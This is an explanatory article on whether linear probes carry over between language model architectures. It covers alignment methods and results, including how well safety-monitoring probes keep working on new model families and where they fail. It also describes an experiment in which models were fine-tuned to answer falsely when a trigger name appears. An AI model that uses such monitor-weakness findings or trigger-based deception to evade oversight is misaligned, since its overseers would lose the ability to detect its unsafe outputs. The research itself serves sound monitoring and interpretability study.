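# Transfer of linear probes across language model architectures, and whether shared ancestry explains it

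## Linear probes, hidden states and the claim of substrate independence

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers use probes to study what models represent. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) notes that some developers also use them to monitor for misuse. A probe normally works only on the model it was trained on. But in several recent experiments, a probe from one model kept much of its accuracy on another after the experimenters translated between the two models' internal coordinates.

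It is unsettled what a probe's successful transfer between architectures means. Language models of every design may come to represent truth or harmfulness in the same way. But the probes in these experiments may also have transferred because the models learned from the same web pages, or because one started as a copy of the other.

### From text to hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to each vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, which many papers call an activation. The length of the hidden state is fixed for each model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a length of 2,880 for both open models. After the last layer,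 the model turns the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The architecture of a model is the design of this computation. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer's update has two parts. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step for layer l as

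hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention update + feed-forward update.

Attention draws on the hidden states of the current token and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward part processes each token separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Attention can therefore draw on the entire text only at the last token, which is why *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), like much earlier work, uses the hidden state from that token.

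A transformer has to keep something in memory for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. A state-space model carries the past in a running state of fixed size instead. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced the best-known design of this kind. Its core is a short recurrence:

rₜ = Aₜrₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜrₜ.

Here xₜ is the input from token t, rₜ is the running state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ controls how much of the previous state is kept, and Bₜ controls how much of the new input is added. Mamba adjusts Aₜ and Bₜ based on the current token, so it can retain information from some tokens longer than from others.

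A probe usually reads the hidden state, which is different from the running state. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Universality* that a Mamba layer, like a transformer layer, starts from a vector for each token, computes an update and adds it on. Both kinds of model therefore have a hidden state for each token at each layer. It is easy to save the wrong vector, however, because a Mamba layer returns its own update and the earlier sum separately, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe*. Saving only the sum gives the hidden state from one layer too early, with a relative error of 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.

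A mixture of experts keeps attention but replaces the feed-forward part with many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. The smaller gpt-oss model has 32 experts in each such block. For every token, a small linear router scores the experts, and the model runs only the top four and adds up their weighted outputs. Two neighbouring tokens can therefore pass through different weights, though their hidden states have the same form as in a model without experts.

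According to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), transformers remain the industry standard, but several large models now combine attention with state-space or similar layers. Two models with different architectures may therefore differ a little or a lot.

### How to train and score a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the model on them, and records the hidden state h at one layer and one token. A fitting method such as logistic regression then finds a vector w and a number b for the formula

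score(h) = w·h + b

so that texts with the property tend to score high and the others low. The model itself does not change. If hidden states had only two numbers, with w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, a statement with hidden state (3, 1) would score 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. A native probe is one whose training and test data both come from the same model.

The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

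AUROC = P(score(h⁺) > score(h⁻)) + ½ P(score(h⁺) = score(h⁻)).

A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.2, and three false ones scores of 0.3, −0.6 and −1.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Now suppose a probe from another model wins only six of the nine pairs on the same statements, for an AUROC of 0.67. Dividing 0.67 by 0.89 would suggest that it kept three quarters of the performance, but half of the scale is free to anyone who guesses. The retained signal corrects for this:

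retained signal = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5).

In the example it is 0.167/0.389, or 43 percent.

The number b shifts every score equally, so it has no effect on the AUROC. A transferred probe can therefore rank statements well even when its cut-off between "true" and "false" is in the wrong place. The retained signal also overstates how well a probe transfers when the native probe is nearly perfect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three models from different families, where the best native probes scored 0.96 to 0.98. The transferred probes retained 81 to 91 percent of the signal, but only 65 to 79 percent on a scale that measures how far apart the two groups of scores lie.

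### Information, geometry and function

When someone reports that a probe "transfers", the finding may support any of three claims, which rise in strength:

- The information is there: a new probe, trained on the target model, can read the property.
- The geometry is shared: a fixed probe from a source model works on the target once an alignment map, or some other common coordinate system, connects the two spaces.
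- The function is shared: the target model uses the aligned direction in its own computation.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, provide evidence for the claim about information. They fine-tuned a Mamba model and a transformer to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on easy questions where "Alice" appeared instead, and tested whether the probes could find the right answer to hard "Bob" questions. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. But each model had its own probe, so the models could have stored the answer in unrelated ways. Both had also trained on SlimPajama, so the shared text could explain why both had the information.

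Two models can hold the same information but arrange it differently. Suppose one model stores the truth of a statement, y, and its length, z, as (y, z), and another stores them as (z, y). The probe w = (1, 0) gives truth in the first model and length in the second. A new probe trained on the second model would work perfectly, and so would the old one after a map that swaps the coordinates. Something similar happened when Bakker and Louizos copied ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose hidden states have the same number of dimensions. The probes performed at chance.

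Common coordinates do not always make a probe transfer, either. Bakker and Louizos described each input by its angular distances to a fixed set of reference inputs, which gives every model the same kind of coordinates. They trained probes on four models to predict, early in a solution to a mathematics problem, whether the solution would turn out correct. On a fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probes reached AUROCs of 0.524 to 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.785 to 0.787, so the information was clearly present in that model, but the transferred probes kept only about a tenth of the above-chance performance.

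GPT-OSS-20B was the only mixture of experts in that test, but the experiment cannot show whether its architecture caused the failure. The model differs from the others in many other ways, and probes for the correct answers to trivia questions transferred to it with an AUROC of 0.944. Transfer can also fail between models with the same architecture. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) covers probes moved from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. They did reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on code and on telling languages apart, and retraining them on the larger model fixed this. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the target model lacks the information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes the same point about probes applied to reformatted text.

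Testing the claim about function requires changing the hidden state, because a probe can read information the model never uses. A common test is to delete the probe's direction and check whether the model gets worse at its task. Jiang shows why this is not enough. Suppose a model stores y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly fitted probe can still recover y exactly. Whether the model's performance drops depends only on which copy it used. Jiang found that refitted probes did recover their accuracy in small transformers and Mamba models. But when Jiang removed directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance, the accuracy of two pretrained models fell by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, compared with under 3 percent for random deletions of the same size. Those models therefore did depend on the information,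 though Jiang did not move any direction from one model to another.

Sadeghi and Becker tested steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state to push the model's output. The steering directions they carried over had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own directions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a lower share than the probes kept. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had fixed beforehand, and some of the loss may come from the maps between models. Still, a good score for a carried probe is little evidence of how well steering will work. Even within one model, steering with the best truthfulness probe moved the answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering with the difference between the average true and average false hidden states, when both had the same side effect on neutral text.

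Such tests are needed even when models behave similarly. Wang, Tse and Zhu's *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compared transformer, state-space and hybrid models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and found that models with similar performance could still differ internally.

### What substrate independence means

In the philosophy of mind, substrate independence is the idea that a mind could run on different physical materials. The much narrower claim about probes is that models represent a property in the same way whatever their architecture. Here "substrate" means the design of the network, and the models may all run on identical chips. Wang, Ge and colleagues study a closely related idea, which they call architectural universality.

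Training a new probe on each model cannot establish substrate independence in this sense. That requires at least a shared geometry between models with substantially different architectures, and some reason to think the models did not inherit it from a common source. Even complete success would tell us only about the models' representations, not whether any of them has experiences. A probe that detects "true" or "sad" in two networks shows that both encode the distinction, which they could do with or without having experiences.

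### Why a probe might transfer

The best-known reason to expect transfer comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. Huh and colleagues found that better language models match vision models more closely in which items they represent as near neighbours. The match reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot.

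Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wide networks look similar by chance on some measures, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs overall. It also showed that searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score further. After correction, CKA's correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that of near-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. These comparisons were between language and vision models, so they do not directly test similarity between two language models. They still give reason for caution about probe transfer, because a linear probe divides the whole space with a flat boundary, and agreement about near neighbours does not guarantee that the same boundary works in both models.

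When a fixed probe does transfer, there are four rival explanations, and more than one may be at work:

- Common structure in language and the world. Any good model of text may have to pick up the same regularities. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found very similar changes in behaviour during training across three architectures and two corpora. Their evidence concerns outputs, though, and similar outputs can come from different hidden states.
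- Shared lineage. The models may have training text, a teacher or starting weights in common. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), alignment improved transfer between two unrelated base models, but not to the level found within a family.
- Shared architectural constraints. A transformer and a Mamba model move information between tokens differently, yet both add updates to a vector layer by layer and predict the next token from the result. That common skeleton may favour similar representations.
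- Measurement artefacts. The probe may respond to something trivial. In most datasets of harmful requests, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the harmful and harmless prompts use such different words that a classifier with access to the text alone does almost as well as a probe. For truth the problem is often smaller: *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) puts wording alone close to chance on most of the truth datasets it examines.

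Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text without labels, so the maps cannot have learned the concepts from labelled examples. But they used models that were already trained and did not control their training data, so their result of 81 to 91 percent is compatible with a common structure in language, shared training text and shared architectural constraints.

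## How to carry a probe from one model to another

### Why copying the weights fails

A probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, so it fits only models with hidden states of the same size. Bakker and Louizos worked with hidden states ranging from 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe from Qwen2.5-3B has no weights for half of the numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state.

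Equal widths are not enough either, because training does not fix which direction in the hidden state represents which feature. As Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, replacing every hidden state h at some layer with Mh, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the model's function unchanged if M⁻¹ is built into the layers that take h as input. But a probe w must then become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to produce the same scores.

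This is why the probes that Bakker and Louizos copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance. Their AUROC averaged 0.480 across six sets of trivia questions and both directions of transfer, against 0.940 for the same pair of models in anchor coordinates, which are the angular distances to reference inputs. Individual scores for the copied probes ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, because a copied w is an arbitrary direction in the new model and can rank the answers correctly or backwards by accident. Both models are transformers trained largely on web text, but this did not give them common coordinates.

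Even two models trained with the same recipe end up with different coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models with the same architecture and training text but different random seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a limited set of directions called features, on the first model. It did very badly on the others, with explained variance as low as −2.11, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. After McCann rotated the other models' hidden states to match the first model's, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were as large as one would expect of random rotations.

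Those scores overstate the recovery. In a much smaller model that McCann also tested, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real hidden states scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score may show only that the rotation lined up the overall spread of the data. A stricter test measures how closely each feature's activations correlate across the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the rotation raised that correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, so it accounted for a good part of the difference between seeds but not all.

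Coordinates also drift within a single training run. An autoencoder for the finished Pythia model scored −0.86 on a checkpoint from early in training, but 0.73 after a rotation. McCann's post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, warns that this result comes from one layer of one model.

### Least squares and ridge regression

To align two models, a researcher runs the same n texts through both and records pairs of hidden states. The source model's hidden states form the rows of a matrix S, and the target's form the rows of T. Before fitting anything, the researcher subtracts each matrix's average row from every row in that matrix.

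Pairing single tokens takes care because models split text differently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, paired each token with the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later. Using one vector for the whole text, such as the average over its tokens, avoids the problem.

The most flexible of the usual methods looks for the matrix W that brings TW as close as possible to S. Ordinary least squares gives

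W = (TᵀT)⁻¹TᵀS.

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large entries, which keeps the solution stable when texts are few or the target's coordinates overlap:

W = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹TᵀS.

The matrix W maps a target hidden state t, written as a row, to tW in the source's coordinates. The source probe, with weights w, gives it the score (tW)w, which equals t(Ww). The carried probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe on the target, with weights Ww.

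The map can rotate, stretch and skew the space, or flatten some directions altogether. It preserves weighted averages, so a point halfway between two others stays halfway, but distances and angles can change. It also has many entries to estimate. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, fitted maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries (about 4.2 million) from only 128 texts, whereas Gorbett and Jana had about 1.55 million token pairs for one of their comparisons.

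### Procrustes rotation

The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. It looks for the matrix R that brings TR closest to S, subject to RᵀR = I. *Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the standard solution, which needs no search:

TᵀS = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ.

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix TᵀS into two rotations or reflections, U and Vᵀ, and a set of stretches, Σ. Leaving out the stretches gives R, and the carried probe is Rw.

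Suppose the source model represents each of four statements as a hidden state with two numbers, and the probe w = (1, 0) reads the first number. The target model's hidden states for the same statements are the source's rotated by 90 degrees.

| Statement | Source | Target | Copied probe's score | Carried probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| True | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
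| False | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| False | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

The copied probe gives the true and the false statements the same pair of scores, so its AUROC is 0.5. The Procrustes solution starts from TᵀS, which has rows (0, −4) and (16, 0) and stretches of 16 and 4. Setting both stretches to 1 gives R, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The carried probe is Rw = (0, 1), which uses the target's second number and separates the statements perfectly.

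A rotation cannot correct every difference between two models' hidden states. Suppose the target also skews the space, which rearranges the statements without losing information. Its hidden states are now (−1, 5) and (1, −1) for the true statements and (−1, 1) and (1, −5) for the false ones. The best rotation gives a carried probe of about (0.51, 0.86), which scores the true statements 3.8 and −0.3 and the false ones 0.3 and −3.8, for an AUROC of 0.75. Least squares gives the probe (3, 1), which separates them perfectly.

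A rotation preserves every distance and angle between inputs. *StateBridge* (2026) notes that ridge regression distorts them even when its average error is low. Requiring a rotation restricts the map's shape more than its number of parameters. At a width of 4,096, a rotation still has 8.4 million free parameters, half as many as an unrestricted linear map.

The textbook version needs models of equal width, but Murphy and Brostow apply the same formula to a rectangular TᵀS when the widths differ. The resulting map rotates within a set of matched directions and drops the rest. The number of matched directions cannot exceed the smaller width or n − 1, where n is the number of texts, so a few hundred texts cannot determine a rotation of a space with thousands of dimensions.

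### Generalized Procrustes Analysis

With more than two models, a researcher could fit a map for every pair, but Generalized Procrustes Analysis puts all of them into one shared space. Gabriel and colleagues used it on four transformers and a Mamba model. They first reduced each model's hidden states to its D principal directions, the ones along which they vary most, which also solves the problem of unequal widths. With Xₘ for the reduced hidden states of model m, the method chooses a rotation Rₘ for each of the M models to minimise

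Σₘ ‖XₘRₘ − G‖², where G = (1/M) Σₘ XₘRₘ.

G is the average of the rotated models. The algorithm rotates every model towards G with the Procrustes formula, recomputes G, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. A researcher can then train a probe on one model's points in the shared space and apply it unchanged to another model's points.

With D = 100, each rotation has only 4,950 free parameters. The method preserves distances and angles within the chosen directions and discards everything outside them. A property that accounts for little of a model's variation could therefore be discarded, even if a native probe detects it well.

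### Anchor coordinates

Anchor coordinates need no fitted map at all. With k reference texts, a₁ to aₖ, the coordinates of a text x are

r(x) = (θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(aₖ))), with θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)).

A probe trained on r(x) in the source model works on the same k numbers computed in the target. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the target's hidden states leaves the angles unchanged, but skewing them does not.

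This version uses one layer from each model. Bakker and Louizos mostly used another, which joins the hidden states from all layers end to end and takes angles between the resulting vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 131,072 numbers into 300 or 600, depending on the task. Each layer can be rotated differently without changing these angles. However, layers whose hidden states have larger norms influence the angles more, because Bakker and Louizos did not rescale the layers.

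Results changed little between 100 and 400 anchors. The scaling of the coordinates mattered more for some probes. When Bakker and Louizos standardised the coordinates with the target's own anchors instead of the source's training data, the scores of linear probes changed by only about 0.01, but the average AUROC of small neural networks used as probes rose from 0.577 to 0.765 on one safety dataset.

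The methods differ in how much they can change one model's representations to match another's. The last column gives examples from the experiments in this section.

| Method | What it preserves | Free parameters | Paired inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares or ridge | Weighted averages | 16.8 million at width 4,096 | 128 texts to 1.55 million tokens |
| Procrustes rotation | Distances and angles | 8.4 million at width 4,096 | 6,000 words |
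| Generalized Procrustes | Distances and angles within D directions | 4,950 per model at D = 100 | 128 texts |
| Anchor coordinates | Angles to the anchors | None | 300 or 600 texts |

### The regression inside a least-squares map

A carried probe looks like the source's probe in new coordinates. With a least-squares or ridge map, it is also something else. Putting the formula for W into the carried probe gives

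Ww = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹Tᵀ(Sw).

Sw is the list of scores that the source probe gives the n texts. The right-hand side is the formula for a ridge regression that predicts those scores from the target's hidden states. A researcher could therefore delete S, keep only the score for each text, and get exactly the same weights by training a new probe on the target to predict those scores.

This matters most when the texts come from the task itself. If the source probe is accurate, it gives high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones, so its scores serve as labels. Although the procedure uses no target labels and leaves the source probe fixed, fitting the map in effect trains a new probe on the target. This can succeed on any model from which a linear probe can read the property, however that model represents it. Least squares scored 1 in the skewed example above for this reason. Success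 with such a map fitted on task texts therefore shows little more than that the target contains the information.

Gorbett and Jana's experiments show how large the effect can be. They trained linear classifiers on vectors from one embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector, and applied them to mapped vectors from another. The classifiers sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for (TREC), news stories by topic (AG News) and encyclopedia entries by type (DBpedia). Gorbett and Jana fitted the maps first on each task's own training texts and later on Wikipedia and film reviews. These are the accuracies, in percent, when an OpenAI model's classifier read vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B:

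| Dataset | Guessing | Classifier on its own model | Map from task texts | Map from unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 17 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 58.4 |
| AG News | 25 | 92.6 | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| DBpedia | 7 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 66.7 |

With task texts, the classifier lost less than one point. With unrelated texts, it kept between half and four fifths of its above-chance accuracy. Adding 128 of the task's own texts to the unrelated ones raised the DBpedia figure to 95.8. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces depends little on the task. The right-hand column supports much of that claim, but the near-perfect scores beside it do not, because a new classifier trained on the second model would also do well.

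Some studies train the map on the task's outcome. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) calls this task loss matching, as opposed to direct matching, which compares only the hidden states. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that task loss matching can make very distant layers look almost interchangeable, even when they are known to do different things. This happens because the map produces hidden states unlike any the receiving network normally has. Direct matching avoided this problem in their tests, but the regression identity gives direct matching on task texts a similar weakness when only a linear probe reads the mapped hidden state.

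### Stricter tests

One remedy is to fit the map on text unrelated to the property. The identity still holds, but the scores no longer act as labels. On encyclopedia text, for example, a truth probe's scores may vary with topic, style or sentence length. A map that reproduces this variation in the target model will separate true from false statements only if the same relation between the models also holds for truth. Which text counts as unrelated depends on the probe. Film reviews would be a poor choice for a sentiment probe because they are full of sentiment.

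When a probe fails through such a map, the failure is harder to interpret. *Linear operators between language model families*, a code repository with results for six model families, includes maps fitted on general web text that explained 0.440 of the variance on similar text but only 0.172 on code. A probe might therefore fail because the models differ, or because the text used to fit the map didn't cover the relevant part of the space.

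Another remedy is to restrict the map. A Procrustes rotation depends on all of S, not only on the probe's scores, and it cannot stretch a faint direction or change the angle between two directions to suit one probe. If it works, the property must have a similar position relative to everything else the models represent. A rotation fitted on task texts can still make transfer too easy. If truth is the largest difference among the texts in both models, the rotation will line up the two truth directions simply because they are the largest. A rotation fitted on unrelated text avoids both problems.

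Anchor coordinates require no fitting to the target model, but they can fail even when the target plainly contains the information, as happened with the mathematics probes on GPT-OSS-20B. They also have a weakness when the anchors come from the task, because a probe can put positive weight on the anchors with one label and negative weight on the rest. In the target, this roughly means comparing a text with the two groups of examples, which could work even if the finer arrangement of the anchors differed between the models.

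Bakker and Louizos tested that arrangement without relying on labels. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match 600 anchors between two models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7 percent correctly, compared with 0.16 percent for random matching. On two datasets, model pairs from the same family scored 20.6 and 46.8 percent, while pairs from different families scored 10.3 and 5.3 percent. Some of the geometry is therefore shared between families. However, all these models are transformers, and the test did not control for what text they were trained on, so common structure in language, shared architecture and shared training text all remain possible explanations.

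### Which layers to compare

Two models rarely have the same number of layers, so researchers usually match layers by relative depth. If the layers of a model are numbered from 0 to L − 1, layer l has relative depth l/(L − 1). Layer 25 of a 32-layer model has a relative depth of about 0.8, which corresponds to layer 22 of a 28-layer model.

Trying many pairs of layers and reporting the one with the best test score on the target model uses the target's labels. Bakker and Louizos avoided this by choosing layers using only source models. The resulting single-layer probes did not consistently beat the all-layer version, which doesn't require choosing layers.

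The evidence is mixed on which layers can be aligned. Gorbett and Jana mapped hidden states between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths, then used the receiving model's output head, the final step that scores possible next tokens, to answer multiple-choice questions from the mapped states. Accuracy was zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth. At the last layer it was 70 percent in one direction and 58 percent in the other. They conclude that the models are compatible only in the last one or two layers. But the output head is trained to read the last layer, so it might decode a hidden state from the middle badly even after a perfect map.

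Gabriel and colleagues used a test that does not have this problem. They mapped a text's hidden state into another model and checked whether its nearest neighbour among 32 candidates was the same text. In the middle layers, free linear maps succeeded 56 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for guessing. The middle layers are therefore linearly related too, though more weakly than at the end, where the same kind of map reached 82 to 85 percent. These results don't show which layers suit a particular probe, because a property may be easiest to read at a depth where the models as a whole are hard to align.

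### Whether a rotation is enough

The representations of two language models can differ by more than a rotation. Murphy and Brostow point to earlier proofs that some contrastive methods, which learn by comparing pairs of examples, determine a representation up to a rotation. Training with cross-entropy, the usual objective for predicting the next token, determines it only up to an invertible linear map. Skewing a model's last hidden state and undoing the skew in its output weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Gorbett and Jana add that even the linear guarantee requires matching architectures, objectives and data.

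Rotations work best between closely related models. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a rotation aligned the later layers of convolutional networks with different random starts as accurately as a general linear map did. Between language models from different families, the results depend on the test. In the repository on model families, a rotation explained 0.22 of the variance, while a general linear map explained 0.46. Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation was 92 percent as effective as a general linear map at steering one model towards a word with a vector from another. They used models from five families, fitting the rotation on 6,000 words and testing it on 300 others.

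The two results measure different things. Murphy and Brostow aligned vectors that describe how a hidden state affects the output, not the hidden states themselves, so their figure gives little direct evidence about probes. Explained variance penalizes a pure rotation because, unlike a free map, it cannot shrink its predictions when the relation is noisy. If two matched coordinates of equal spread have a correlation of 0.68, the best scaled prediction explains 0.46 of the variance, but an unscaled one explains only 0.36. Some of the repository's gap could therefore appear even if a rotation were the right kind of map. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe might still work after a rotation that explains little of the variance.

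The amount of data also affects the comparison. At the last layer, the shared space of Gabriel and colleagues matched 91 to 93 percent of texts correctly, beating free linear maps. But a free map with millions of entries can easily overfit 128 texts, so the rotations may have done better because they have fewer parameters to fit. In the middle layers, the free maps did much better despite the risk of overfitting, which is better evidence that rotations within 100 principal directions miss real structure there. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off between models trained on different languages. More flexible maps had lower error than a rotation but were worse at finding matching sentences.

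## What happened when fixed probes were moved between model families

The broadest direct evidence on fixed-probe transfer comes from Bakker and Louizos. They trained each probe on one model's anchor coordinates, froze it and applied it to other models, using the target's labels only for scoring. Every model in their transfer tests was a transformer with ordinary feed-forward blocks, except GPT-OSS-20B, which is a mixture of experts. Their results therefore mostly show the effect of changing the developer and training recipe while keeping the architecture nearly the same.

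### Four properties in two groups of models

The first group had six instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. They answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and from SciQ and MMLU, which here cover science and general knowledge. One probe predicted which option the model would choose and another predicted which was correct, both at the last token of the prompt. Both probes used 300 anchors.

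The same six models also replied to prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and a probe with 600 anchors was used to predict that label from the hidden states.

Several of these models solved too few mathematics problems to train a probe on, so Bakker and Louizos used a second group for that task: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The probe used 300 anchors and the average hidden state over the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the finished solution would be correct.

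Each target had three or five possible sources. Bakker and Louizos report the average result across these sources and the result for one selected source, whose probe had worked best on the other source models. Selecting a source requires labels from the source models but not from the target. Their main figures for retained signal use the selected source. The table also gives the retained signal for the average source, calculated from their AUROCs. The native probes in the table use anchor coordinates too.

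| Property | Native AUROC | Average source | Selected source | Signal retained, average source | Signal retained, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 98% | 99.1% |
| The correct answer | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 89% | 90.7% |
| Safety of the reply | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 76% | 85.0% |
| Correctness of a solution | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 79% | 88.1% |

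The figure for the model's own answer is the highest but the least informative. Just before a model answers "B", its last hidden state has to lead to the token "B". The anchors include many prompts to which the model also answers "B", and a new prompt with the same answer probably lies close to them in any model.

The figure for the correct answer partly repeats that result, because the models usually chose correctly. With two options, they were right 95.8 percent of the time on SciQ and 87.4 percent on MMLU, so a probe that detected only the model's choice would do well on both. On two-option TruthfulQA, where the models were right only 68.8 percent of the time, the selected probes reached 0.731 and native probes reached 0.891.

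This shortcut isn't available for safety and mathematics, so they are better evidence that different families arrange something similarly. The mathematics result is strong by one standard, since the selected probes matched the 0.779 scored by ordinary native probes trained on raw hidden states. For safety, the AUROC somewhat overstates how useful the transferred probes would be. A monitor has to work at a low false-alarm rate, and when Bakker and Louizos allowed 10 percent, native probes caught 82 percent of unsafe BeaverTails replies while the selected probes caught 64 percent. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66 and 53 percent.

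### Where the same probes failed

Transfer failed most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, where the mathematics probes performed close to chance and retained about a tenth of the native signal. Doubling the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 solutions did not help.

The poor transfer to GPT-OSS-20B may come from a difference in the text rather than from the model's mixture-of-experts architecture. Bakker and Louizos ran the model at medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens probably contain a different kind of text from the first 128 tokens of a direct solution. A probe that had learned to recognize a promising start in one style might fail on the other, regardless of architecture.

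The safety probes did worse on new families too, and not only on the mixture of experts. Bakker and Louizos selected source probes within the original six models and then applied them to three models from outside the group:

| Target | BeaverTails, transferred | BeaverTails, native | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
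| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

On Toxic-chat, Gemma-3-12B kept 61 percent of the native signal, while GPT-OSS-20B kept 73 percent. But probes for the correct trivia answer worked on all three models, with average AUROCs of 0.902 to 0.944. Neither a model's family nor its use of a mixture-of-experts architecture determines whether a probe will transfer to it.

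Shared ancestry doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. On two-option TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B from another model scored near or below chance, with an average of 0.464, although the model's own probe worked well. The failed probes included one from Llama-3.1-8B, which is in the same family.

Transfer also sometimes worked in one direction and failed in the other. On BeaverTails, the safety probe from Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.829 on Mistral-7B, while Mistral's probe scored 0.429 on Llama, worse than guessing. Over both safety datasets, Mistral's probes averaged 0.664 on other models, while those from the other five source models averaged between 0.821 and 0.876. This asymmetry may arise because probes trained on different models pick out different features that correlate with the label, only some of which mean the same thing in other models. If two models simply shared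 a geometry for unsafe text, one would expect transfer to work about equally well in both directions.

### Whether the result depends on relatives

The six-model group includes two Llamas and two Qwen2.5 models, so some of the retained signal could come from transfer between close relatives. Bakker and Louizos split the average-source safety results by family. The average AUROC was 0.849 for pairs within a family and 0.808 for pairs from different families. Only four of the 30 source-target combinations fall within a family, so dropping them barely changes the overall average of 0.814. Transfer between different families retained about 75 percent of the native signal.

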